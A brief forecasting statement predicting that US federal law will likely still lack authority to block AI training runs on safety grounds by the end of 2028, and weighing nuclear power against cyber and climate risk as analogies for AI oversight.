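At the end of 2028, US federal law will probably still not let any agency block an AI training run on safety grounds. If Congress grants that authority before an AI accident kills many people, the handling of nuclear power will have been a better guide to AI oversight than the handling of cyber and climate risk.
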